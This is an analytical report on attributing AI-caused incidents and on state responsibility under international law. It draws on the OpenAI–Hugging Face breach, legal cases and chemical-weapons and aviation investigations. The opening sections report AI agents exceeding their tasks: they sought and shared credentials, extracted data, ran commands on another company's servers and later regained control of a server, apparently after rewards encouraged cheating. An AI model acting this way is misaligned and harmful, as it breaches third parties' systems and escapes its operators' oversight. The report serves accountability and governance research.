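An AI model is a set of files, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. Each running copy is a separate agent with its own task and its own record of what it has done. "The AI that attacked Hugging Face" could therefore mean a model, a single agent or the whole group of agents. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", while OpenAI describes many agents running on two models. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, but cannot rule out a small contribution from other models.

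The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and the names did not identify them reliably. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. Two agents used versions of this name. The first, PHASEONE10841, started the message board. The second arrived about ten hours later with the same task and a much larger computing allowance. It received the first agent's notes and went on to direct hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the second agent's orders.

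Responsibility for the break-in is just as hard to assign to one agent. PHASEONE10841 seems to have prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials. Another agent found some, posted them for everyone and later discovered a way to extract data from the company's servers. A third reproduced that method and shared it, and a fourth gained the ability to run its own commands on the servers. Many of the coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, but others were still active when Hugging Face shut them out the next day.

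On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model used material left behind by earlier agents, which had since stopped, to regain control of the software server. Switching off the agent that did the most damage would therefore not have ended the danger. OpenAI stopped using the main research model and the models derived from it, but on 29 July it was still finding and shutting down another saved version from the same family.

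Descriptions of the models changed as well. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. The later technical report described the second model as a research prototype that was never meant for release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI added that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. According to the technical report, the model in the separate attack of 19 July came from Astra's family but had different later training. A government that had asked only whether Astra was responsible would have received an accurate answer without learning about the closely related model.

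These distinctions matter little to a victim seeking compensation, who needs to know who was running the agents. OpenAI was running all of them. Whether a state would be legally responsible for such a company's agents is a separate question. But if agents from several companies had used the same message board, investigators would have needed to know which agent gave an order, which one carried it out and which company was operating each. Developers could make these facts easier to establish by giving every agent an identifier that it cannot change, and by recording the model version, the operator and any instructions from other agents.

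Wijk and colleagues show that some reconstruction is possible without such identifiers. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated from the results that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This work required privileged access to one company's files and would be much harder with records spread across several companies and countries.

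METR wants companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to ask what drove the agents' behaviour and how those motives arose from training and the conditions of use. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. The Hugging Face inquiry answered only some of these questions because the effect of training was outside its scope. The explanation that rewards had encouraged cheating therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI says it worked with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of the incident, but that is not the same as an outside study of the training data.

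### The cases nobody reports

A few cases that companies chose to describe cannot show how often such incidents occur or how long it usually takes to find the cause. Intrusions that nobody traced to an AI system are missing, so the nine days at Hugging Face may be unusually short. Published accounts can also be wrong at first. Dubach reports that Hugging Face softened its claim about the answer keys and that OpenAI added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. A treaty body that had acted on the first versions would have needed a way to revise its finding.

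Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with security specialists, its own AI tools and logs that the agents had failed to remove. The developer admitted its part within a day of discovering it and shared what it had found. If the agents had been running on a model that anyone could download, there might have been no developer's logs to match against the victim's. An operator who meant to do harm would also have had a strong reason to destroy any logs.

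None of the three cases tested attribution while people were dying or while a government suspected a rival of attacking it. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the agents at Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company. Between 13 and 20 July, officials in Washington could not have determined from Hugging Face's evidence whether the agents had come from one.

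## Court rulings and codified law: when a state answers for harm done by AI

Under international law, a state isn't responsible for everything that people and companies do on its territory. A claimant must show that the conduct counts as the state's own or that the state failed to take reasonable care, unless the state has agreed in advance to pay for certain damage regardless of fault. So even if officials in Washington had traced the agents inside Hugging Face to a Chinese company on the first day, China would not automatically have been responsible for what they did.

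The June 2026 access to Australia's Medicare portal, which the government heard about only in September, can serve as a test of each rule. The assumptions are that the agent belonged to a private company in another country, that nobody told it to enter the portal, and that no foreign official knew about the access.

### Organs of the state and bodies with public powers

Most of the rules on state responsibility are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission (2001) completed. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as a statement of customary law, which binds states without their signature. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

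Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of all its organs, including parliament, the army and city councils. If a government's own AI safety institute lost control of an agent during a test and the agent broke into a foreign hospital, the state would probably have to answer for the break-in as its own act. Article 4 would not apply if the same incident arose from a private laboratory's test. Under Article 7, an organ's conduct in an official capacity is still attributed to the state even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

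When a state organ deploys an AI agent, the relevant conduct is best seen as the decision to deploy it, and any damage the agent does as a consequence of that decision. This reasoning applies even if, as a government might object, the agent is neither an organ nor an official, and so is more like a broken tool than a disobedient soldier. Nuno Marques, who researches cybersecurity law at Leeds Beckett University, argues that a state which deploys AI in cyber operations should answer for whatever was reasonably foreseeable. His example is Stuxnet, malware reportedly built to attack particular industrial control systems, which spread well beyond them. He would also hold a state responsible when an enemy manipulates its system by a well-known method, such as planting false training data. Only an unprecedented or highly sophisticated method might break the chain of causation.

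*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes treaty wording for such weapons. A state would be responsible for harm from a weapon's autonomous action "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", whether or not a person chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed parameters and that its control over the system had been adequate.

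They measure control as a weighted average of five scores from 0 to 1, which rate how well the state can understand, predict, override and later audit the system, and how much time it has to intervene. The threshold for purely civilian targets is 0.98, and even the well-run system they imagine scores only 0.91. They acknowledge that the weights are illustrative. The wording is a more serious weakness. Read literally, the main clause does not cover an agent that exceeds its authorization, so the state needs no defence. Article 7 covers conduct beyond an organ's authority, so drafters who want to cover emergent behaviour should leave out the words about parameters.

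Article 5 extends attribution to private bodies that exercise governmental authority under national law, such as a company that runs a prison or checks passports. If that company's AI agent wrongly detained a foreign citizen, the state would be responsible. The rule would not cover the same company's research laboratory, because the body must be acting in its public capacity at the time. The developer in the Medicare case was neither a state organ nor a body with public powers, so Australia would need another basis for attribution.

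### Effective control or overall control

Under Article 8, the conduct of a private person or group counts as the state's if they were acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". Courts have disagreed about how much control this requires.

In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, to hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did. In 1986 the court held the United States responsible for its own support, but found that the rebels' general dependence on that support did not make their crimes American acts. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the crimes took place. As Nayak and colleagues note,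 financing, organizing and equipping a force was not enough, even combined with selecting its targets and planning a whole operation.

In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test. They had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on Belgrade's relationship with the Bosnian Serb forces. Under their test, a state had "overall control" of a force if it helped plan and supervise the force's military operations, in addition to providing money and equipment. It did not have to control each operation.

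The Commission's commentary distinguishes *Tadić* as a case about individual criminal guilt and the rules of war, and leaves the degree of control to be judged case by case. Nayak and colleagues read the commentary as adopting the stricter test, effective control, but it does not go that far. The ICJ removed most of the doubt in 2007, when it reaffirmed effective control as the test for state responsibility in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

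Under either test, a state would usually not be responsible for a private developer's runaway agent. A government may have subsidized the developer's data centres, bought its products and approved its exports, but under the *Nicaragua* ruling such support does not amount to control. Nobody in government directed the particular intrusion, and the government has even less control over an agent that disobeyed its own company. The looser test would change little, because the judges in *Tadić* meant it for organized, military-style groups. For individuals and other groups, they still looked for specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards.

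The result can change if a government hired the developer for the operation. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if they ignored particular instructions. If a ministry paid a company to test the national electricity grid and an AI agent entered a neighbouring country's grid, the state would probably not be responsible. If the ministry's officers had supervised the agents hour by hour, the state would probably have had effective control and be responsible for the intrusion.

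In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the AI's autonomy would make little legal difference. The claimant would need evidence that officials directed the people behind the accounts, and Anthropic's logs show what those people told the AI but not who instructed them. *Why AI needs universal accountability*, in Hindustan Times, reports that China rejected the accusation. The Medicare case involves no accusation of this kind. Article 8 doesn't apply if nobody in government gave instructions or controlled the agent.

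### Adopting the conduct afterwards

Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct if it later "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants who took it were not at first acting for Iran, but Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue as a way to pressure the United States. The ICJ ruled that this decision turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Iran was responsible for the earlier period on a different ground, its failure to protect the embassy.

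A state's adoption of conduct must be clear and unequivocal, though a court may infer it from what the state does. Approval alone is not enough because, as the International Law Commission (2007) explains in the fuller commentary in its yearbook, governments often endorse conduct in a general way without taking responsibility for it. A president who praised a company's agents for embarrassing a rival would not have adopted the attack. If the president's intelligence service openly took over the agents' access to the rival's networks and kept using it, the situation would look more like the Tehran case.

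Adoption can also make a state responsible when it is unclear who gave the orders. A group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960, and Israel described them as volunteers. The Commission suggests that Israel's later conduct may have made the capture its own act, even if nobody could prove that Israel had directed the group.

A government may also accept responsibility for conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets. A treaty could encourage this after an AI accident by letting a state accept and pay a claim without admitting carelessness. No state appears to have adopted the access to Medicare as its own conduct. If a foreign agency had secretly obtained copied records from the developer, Australia could cite that as evidence of adoption, but secret use would hardly be unequivocal.

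### The state's own failure to take care

The Tehran ruling shows that a claimant does not always have to prove that the wrongdoers acted for the state. States have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable measures against serious harm to other states. Whether a state met that duty depends on what the government itself did or failed to do.

The ICJ applied this reasoning in its first major case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and the court never decided who had. In 1949 it still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

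In the Corfu Channel case, the judges inferred from circumstantial evidence, including Albania's close watch on the channel, that it knew about the mines in its waters. The mines' location alone was not enough to prove this. The judges allowed circumstantial evidence because a state with exclusive control of its territory may hold all the direct evidence. The same difficulty would arise in an AI case if the servers were in a country that refused to release their logs. A court could draw inferences from what the government was monitoring, but it would need more than the location of the servers.

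*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned two mills that Uruguay had allowed companies to build on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor both private and public operators. The court also required an environmental assessment wherever a project might cause significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify Argentina before authorizing the mills, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. Argentina received a declaration of the breach but no compensation.

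An AI treaty could build on this distinction between procedure and damage. Under Article 14 of the Commission's Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government that let a developer test dangerous agents without isolation might therefore not breach such a duty until an agent escaped. If the treaty also imposed separate duties to license tests, assess them and notify neighbours, other states could complain before an escape.

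To bring a claim over Medicare, Australia would have to identify a duty that the developer's home state had breached. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* points out that the Commission's Articles govern the consequences of a breach but do not create the underlying duties, many of which are still uncertain for AI and cyber operations. States disagree, for example, about whether a foreign intrusion that causes no damage violates sovereignty. The duty to prevent cross-border harm usually requires significant harm, and a tribunal might not consider access to a portal significant. Australia's claim would be stronger if the access had delayed people's treatment or exposed many medical records.

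### What a state must have known

A state can take precautions only against risks it could know about. In the 2007 genocide case, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent begins when a state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. This test is hard to apply to emergent behaviour in AI systems, because a government can argue that its regulators could not be expected to foresee what a system's makers did not.

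Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a claimant has to describe the risk. Nobody could have been expected to predict exactly how and why OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face, but it was much easier to predict that agents trained to break into software might get out of a badly isolated test. A defendant would prefer the narrow description and a claimant the broader one. The broader one seems right for a duty to regulate, because a state that licenses an explosives factory can be expected to guard against an explosion without knowing exactly what would cause it.

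On this broader description, few governments could claim ignorance by 2026. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which many governments had nominated advisers, had already warned about unpredictable behaviour. Company leaders had also issued warnings, which *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats as a reason for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. Such general warnings may oblige a government to find out more and to require basic precautions, but they would not show that any particular measure was compulsory.

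OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the attack, but their government was not responsible for knowing about them merely because a company on its territory did. A claimant could reply that the government didn't know because it had never required companies to report such signs. *Pulp Mills* supports this argument, since due diligence includes monitoring private operators, but no court has decided how much monitoring of AI is reasonable.

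A government might also plead *force majeure*. Article 23 excuses a breach if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it materially impossible to comply. The defence is not available if the state helped to cause the situation or had assumed the risk. If an agent's strange behaviour made an attack impossible to stop once it had begun, the defence might excuse the government's failure to stop it, but would not excuse its failure to set rules for testing agents in the months before.

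The timing of the Medicare access affects whether it was foreseeable, because it happened a month before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Australia could point to earlier warnings and the 2025 espionage campaign, but these gave weaker notice than the Hugging Face attack that a company's own agents might enter an outsider's systems unprompted. If the same thing happened now, the developer's home state would find it much harder to call it unforeseeable.

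### Whether the law already requires states to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states do not need a new treaty to have a duty to regulate AI. They base the duty on the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, and reach it in four steps:

- Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental law and has spread to public health and trade, so they consider it a general principle that also covers AI.
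- The principle can require action as well as permit it. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of due diligence wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
- The right to life obliges a state to protect people as well as not to kill them. The protection extends to threats from private companies and natural disasters.
- The threat need not be certain or imminent. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas that were ten to fifteen years away.

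Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the risks of AI, pass laws to control them and supervise developers. If people die, states must investigate and prosecute those responsible. They leave the exact form of regulation to later work.

Critics of precaution object that it gives up large and fairly certain benefits to avoid a speculative danger. The law professor John McGinnis, for example, would postpone regulation of existential risk until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that waiting for proof of an irreversible disaster may mean acting too late. They also distinguish a cost-effective measure, the cheapest way of achieving a given level of safety, from one whose benefits must exceed its costs. Even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its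 probability.

This is a good answer to the claim that precaution is irrational, but it doesn't show that the law requires precaution. Druzin and colleagues cite a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 found no authoritative ruling recognizing precaution as a principle of general or customary law. They also cite a scholar who thinks it applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution when discussing environmental damage and climate change. Many of the European cases they rely on involved dangers that engineers understood well, such as a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes. For threats to particular individuals, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk", a test that a disputed risk of extinction would not meet.

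The burden of proof is also disputed. Druzin and colleagues think it logical for developers, who hold the information, to show that their products are safe. They admit that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ refused to reverse the burden of proof on the basis of precaution.

Enforcement would also be difficult, even through human rights bodies, which are seen as promising because they already hear complaints. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has not accepted its procedure for individual complaints. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a climate complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes a broader view,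 holding that a state may answer for serious cross-border damage from activities on its territory, but it has no power over China or the United States, the two leading AI states.

The argument is therefore more useful against a state that does nothing than as a source of particular duties. A government that had assessed the risks and required some reporting could plausibly claim to have complied, even if its rules were weak. The Medicare access would not engage the right to life unless it put patients in danger. Australians could complain about a breach of privacy instead, but against a foreign government they would face the same jurisdictional problem as the Portuguese applicants.

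### Causation when many contribute

Marques divides causation into the usual two parts. Factual causation means the harm would not have happened but for the conduct. Legal causation means the connection between the two is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Both are hard to establish when thousands of actors contribute to one harm.

The most important recent guidance is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, delivered on 23 July 2025 at the request of the UN General Assembly. As E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (2025) explains, the opinion doesn't bind particular states as a judgment would, but it is an authoritative statement of the law. States must use all the means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to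 the climate, which in practice includes regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so is responsible for its own omission, so nobody has to attribute a factory's emissions to the government.

To receive compensation, a claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, according to Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*. The judges considered this standard flexible enough for harm that builds up from many sources. They separated the question of whether climate change caused a particular event or trend from how far the resulting damage is attributable to a particular state. Scientists can often answer the first question, but a court has to decide the second on the facts of each case.

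This reasoning fits some systemic AI harms better than others. Gradual disempowerment resembles climate change because many lawful decisions add up and no single company makes much difference. But a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and scientists can estimate each country's share. There is no comparable unit for AI's contribution to lost jobs or lost human control, and no established science for separating it from other economic changes. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could help with that, though probably not soon.

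Fast interactions raise a different problem. In the invented case of the stolen model, every step from the theft onwards passes the "but for" test, so the dispute would be about which step was a direct enough cause of the harm. The climate opinion offers little help because it concerns contributions of the same kind that add together. A treaty could make all the responsible states jointly liable to the victims and leave them to divide the compensation among themselves afterwards.

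Proving that a government's omission caused the harm is harder still. In the 2007 genocide case, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. It awarded no compensation because it could not be sufficiently certain that Serbia would have prevented the killing by meeting that duty. Australia would face the same obstacle. The agent plainly caused the access to Medicare, but Australia would have to show that reasonable regulation abroad would have stopped it.

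The climate opinion may be more helpful on which states can complain about a breach. States owe some climate duties to the whole international community, so a state that has suffered no injury can still demand that a breach stop and not happen again, although it cannot claim compensation for itself. If a treaty treated AI safety duties the same way, any party could object to a reckless training project without first being harmed by it.

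### Paying without fault

The due diligence standard has led to few payments after technological disasters. No state brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, although the fallout damaged farming across much of Europe. The Soviet Union did pay Canada for a much smaller nuclear accident, the 1978 crash of the satellite Cosmos 954, which was covered by a treaty that made it liable regardless of fault.

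Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The claimant has to prove the damage and its cause, but not that the state was careless. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, pays for the launch, or has its territory or facility used for the launch. If there are several launching states, the claimant can claim the full amount from any of them.

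In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 and in 1981 accepted C$3 million, about half its claim and a fifth of its costs. The Soviet Union did not admit liability. The 1972 Space Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property, and it was unclear whether the cost of cleaning up empty land qualified.

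Even this partial success depended on everybody knowing whose satellite it was, and with AI the responsible party would often be unknown. Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault but must still prove that an AI system did the damage and identify who has to pay. States would also find it hard to accept the space rules for models that anyone can download, because a state where a developer released such a model could be liable without limit for what strangers did with it for years afterwards.

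In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks for alternatives in how countries compensate people for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. Features that might transfer to AI include strict liability, shared compensation funds and "channelling", which directs all claims to one party, such as the operator of a nuclear plant. Victims would then not have to work out whether the developer, the cloud company or the customer was at fault. Major insurers are already testing policies that cover losses from chatbots' false statements.

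Tran sorts risks by complexity and how quickly people must respond. Insurance works best when the victims and losses are easy to identify. States usually have to help with the largest nuclear accidents, and insurers cannot bear slow, diffuse harm such as environmental decline. By this reasoning, a fund could compensate the victims of an AI-caused blackout but would do little about gradual disempowerment. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. Tran offers no finished design because rivalry between states makes agreement unlikely.

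The international fund for oil spills offers a model for compensating victims when nobody can identify the AI system responsible. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund, which can pay victims even when nobody knows which ship spilled the oil, provided the victims prove that it came from a tanker. An AI fund could pay once investigators established that AI had materially contributed to a disaster, and recover the money later if they identified the operator. Large developers could finance it in proportion to their revenue or computing power. They would object to paying for a competitor's mistakes, but the fund could charge more to companies with poor safety records.

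In the Medicare case, strict liability would spare Australia from proving that a foreign government had been careless or that regulation would have prevented the access. The claim would then depend on how the treaty defined damage. Under the Space Liability Convention's wording, exposed records would probably not count as damage unless someone was hurt or lost property. An AI treaty meant to cover such a case would have to list the costs of investigating an intrusion, securing the system and warning the people affected as damage.

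## Investigation practice: establishing the event before the cause and the blame

Even a claim on a no-fault compensation fund can't succeed until somebody has established what happened. Governments already have bodies that investigate chemical attacks, plane crashes and epidemics. Some of these bodies treat what happened, what caused it and who is to blame as separate questions, and give each to different people. This has worked best where investigators could get evidence without the help of the government under suspicion.

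### Whether chemicals were used, and by whom

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2014, after repeated allegations of gas attacks in Syria's civil war, its director-general set up a Fact-Finding Mission. The mission could determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as a weapon, but not who. According to the OPCW, its experts interview casualties and doctors, collect samples, and split each sample between laboratories that work independently of one another.

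By about April 2024 the mission had reported on 74 alleged attacks and found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 20 of them. The chemical was chlorine in 14 cases, sarin in three and mustard agent in three. The mission made no such finding in the other 54, possibly because the evidence was too thin rather than because nothing happened.

Syria accepted this narrow mandate, and the experts could confirm a gas attack without addressing who was behind it. To identify the attackers, the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint UN-OPCW body, in August 2015 with support from both Russia and the United States (Arms Control Association, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2017) described its task as identifying those involved "to the greatest extent feasible", including governments and anyone who organized or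 sponsored an attack. It investigated only incidents where the Fact-Finding Mission had already found that chemicals were used or likely used.

The mechanism found Syria's armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It attributed two other attacks to the Islamic State group.

### The fight over who may name the attacker

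The mechanism could continue only if the Security Council renewed its mandate, and Russia, Syria's ally, could veto a renewal. On 17 November 2017, hours before the mandate ran out, Russia vetoed a 30-day extension. Twelve members voted in favour, Bolivia joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). The Russian ambassador said the mechanism had fundamental flaws and that the Council should not rubber-stamp baseless accusations.

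Some of the criticism concerned method, such as Russian officials' objection that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. That was a fair point about the strength of the evidence, but the proposed extension would have given the Council time to discuss changes to the method. Russia had also supported the mechanism before it blamed Russia's ally.

Other governments then moved the task to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its member states voted by 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The Convention requires two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so 82 votes were enough in an organization of 193 states. The decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), also allows any member state investigating an attack on its own territory to ask for help identifying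 the attacker.

McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records the objections. Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is an important part of that power. Iran argued that the Convention gives the OPCW's staff no right to attribute responsibility. Russia equated finding a fact with imposing a punishment, but publishing a finding doesn't by itself coerce anyone. Iran's objection is harder to dismiss because supporters of attribution relied on the member states' general power to oversee the Convention. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid that dispute by writing the power to investigate into its text.

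The opponents then fought over the budget. In October 2018 a budget that included the new work won 27 votes in the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, one short of the required two-thirds. It passed in November, when it went to the full membership. In April 2018, Dutch officials had expelled Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks from near its headquarters. Investigators of an AI catastrophe could expect similar hacking attempts, since they would hold confidential logs and perhaps a copy of a dangerous model.

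### Nine years to one finding

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It has since attributed attacks in four places to Syrian government forces and one attack to the Islamic State group. In the team's fifth report, OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 identified people and affecting dozens more.

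The investigators had to consider two ways the attack might have been faked. Either people were really poisoned and the cylinder was planted, or no chemical weapon was used and people pretended to be ill. The investigators tested the corrosion inside the cylinder and changes in its brass valve and paint for signs of exposure to chlorine. They also simulated more than 40,000 paths the cylinder could have taken to where it came to rest. Investigators of an AI incident would need to take faked evidence just as seriously, because an intruder could edit a company's logs to make its AI agents appear responsible.

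The standard of proof throughout was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is common in international fact-finding and lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The team cannot convict anyone or make a final ruling that a state broke the Convention. The OPCW distinguishes a factual finding, which connects conduct to a person or organization, from a legal finding that the conduct was wrongful. Member states and courts deal with the legal consequences. After the team's first report, for instance, member states suspended Syria's OPCW voting rights.

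That separation is less complete than it sounds. Finding that an air force helicopter dropped the cylinder almost settles attribution, because a state is responsible for its armed forces. Finding that a particular AI model opened a circuit breaker would not identify a responsible state in the same way. Governments may therefore find it easier to accept a factual inquiry into an AI event than one into a chemical attack.

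The investigators were slow largely because Syria kept them out. The OPCW had the cylinder by April 2017, but the Fact-Finding Mission did not confirm the attack until January 2022, and the identification team did not name the air force until January 2026. The team cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, and Syria gave it no help until after President Assad fled in December 2024, when the new authorities opened the country and handed over documents. Dividing the questions between two bodies did not persuade the old government to accept either answer. It had rejected an earlier report as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

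### Air accidents

Air accident investigators work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under the Annex, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Investigators look for causes, but the Annex defines the term so that identifying a cause does not imply fault, and lawsuits and prosecutions run separately.

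In aviation, the duty to investigate depends on an event's effects, so nobody has to know the cause first. An accident is an event in the operation of an aircraft, between boarding and disembarking, that kills or seriously injures somebody or badly damages the aircraft. A missing aircraft also counts. This works partly because everyone can see that an aircraft was involved, whereas AI's involvement in an event will often be in doubt.

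Under Annex 13, the state where an aircraft accident happened normally leads the investigation. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may each send a representative, as may the operator's state, and a preliminary report is due within 30 days. The AI equivalents would be the states of the developer, the operator and the company that owns the servers, though the victims' states would need a place as well. Annex 13 also restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than the investigation, so that crews will speak openly. AI engineers would have the same reason to stay silent if their interviews could be used in lawsuits.

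If investigators suspect sabotage, they must tell the security authorities, and the safety inquiry can continue alongside a criminal one. Both kinds of inquiry followed the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which came down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 with 298 people on board. Ukraine handed the safety investigation to the Netherlands, and in October 2015, fifteen months after the crash, the Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft, without saying who fired it. Airlines then knew what had hit the aircraft, but establishing blame took much longer. Criminal investigators from five countries later traced the missile to a Russian brigade, and a Dutch court convicted three men in 2022. In 2025, almost eleven years after the crash, ICAO's Council found that Russia had breached its obligations, which Russia denies.

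The rule that the state where a crash happens leads the investigation can fail when that state may have caused the crash. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, and officials denied it for three days. Iran still led the safety investigation. Its final report blamed an error by an air defence operator, and Canada and Ukraine rejected that account as inadequate. An AI treaty could avoid this conflict of interest by giving the lead to another state whenever the host government's own systems may have done the damage.

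### When the suspected state holds the evidence

The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of April 1979, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat, is probably the best-documented case of a government hiding a cause. The KGB took hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. The damage was in the victims' chests, which suggested they had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them.

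In 1994, two years after the Russian government admitted the outbreak's military origin, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published the results of two research visits in *Science*. Meselson had earlier considered the official explanation, contaminated meat, plausible. The team mapped where the victims had been at the beginning of April 1979 and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line. The outbreak had been known since 1979, but investigators took about fifteen years to establish its cause, and succeeded largely because people outside the military had kept evidence that the state did not control. Potential victims of an AI incident would need to keep their own logs for the same reason.

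The investigation into the origin of COVID-19 had more openness and less success. WHO set up an advisory group of 27 scientists in 2021. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), they weighed four explanations:

- the virus passed from animals to people, directly or through another species
- it escaped by accident during laboratory work or field research
- it arrived in a market on imported frozen goods
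- researchers deliberately altered it, and it then escaped

They judged that the available evidence best supported an animal origin. They found nothing to favour deliberate alteration over natural mutation, and no new evidence for frozen goods as the source. They could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident, because much of the necessary information had never reached them. WHO (2025) had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and records of the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. In March 2026 it still did not have crucial details about the markets or the laboratories, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026).

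WHO had also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports on the origin, and had not received everything it needed from them either. The scientists had no raw data from any source. They may be right to favor an animal origin, but they relied mostly on published research, and no comparable body of evidence exists for what happened inside the laboratories. The information China withheld is therefore also needed to clear the laboratories if they were not the source.

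Three members of the group, from institutions in China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth resigned two weeks before publication.

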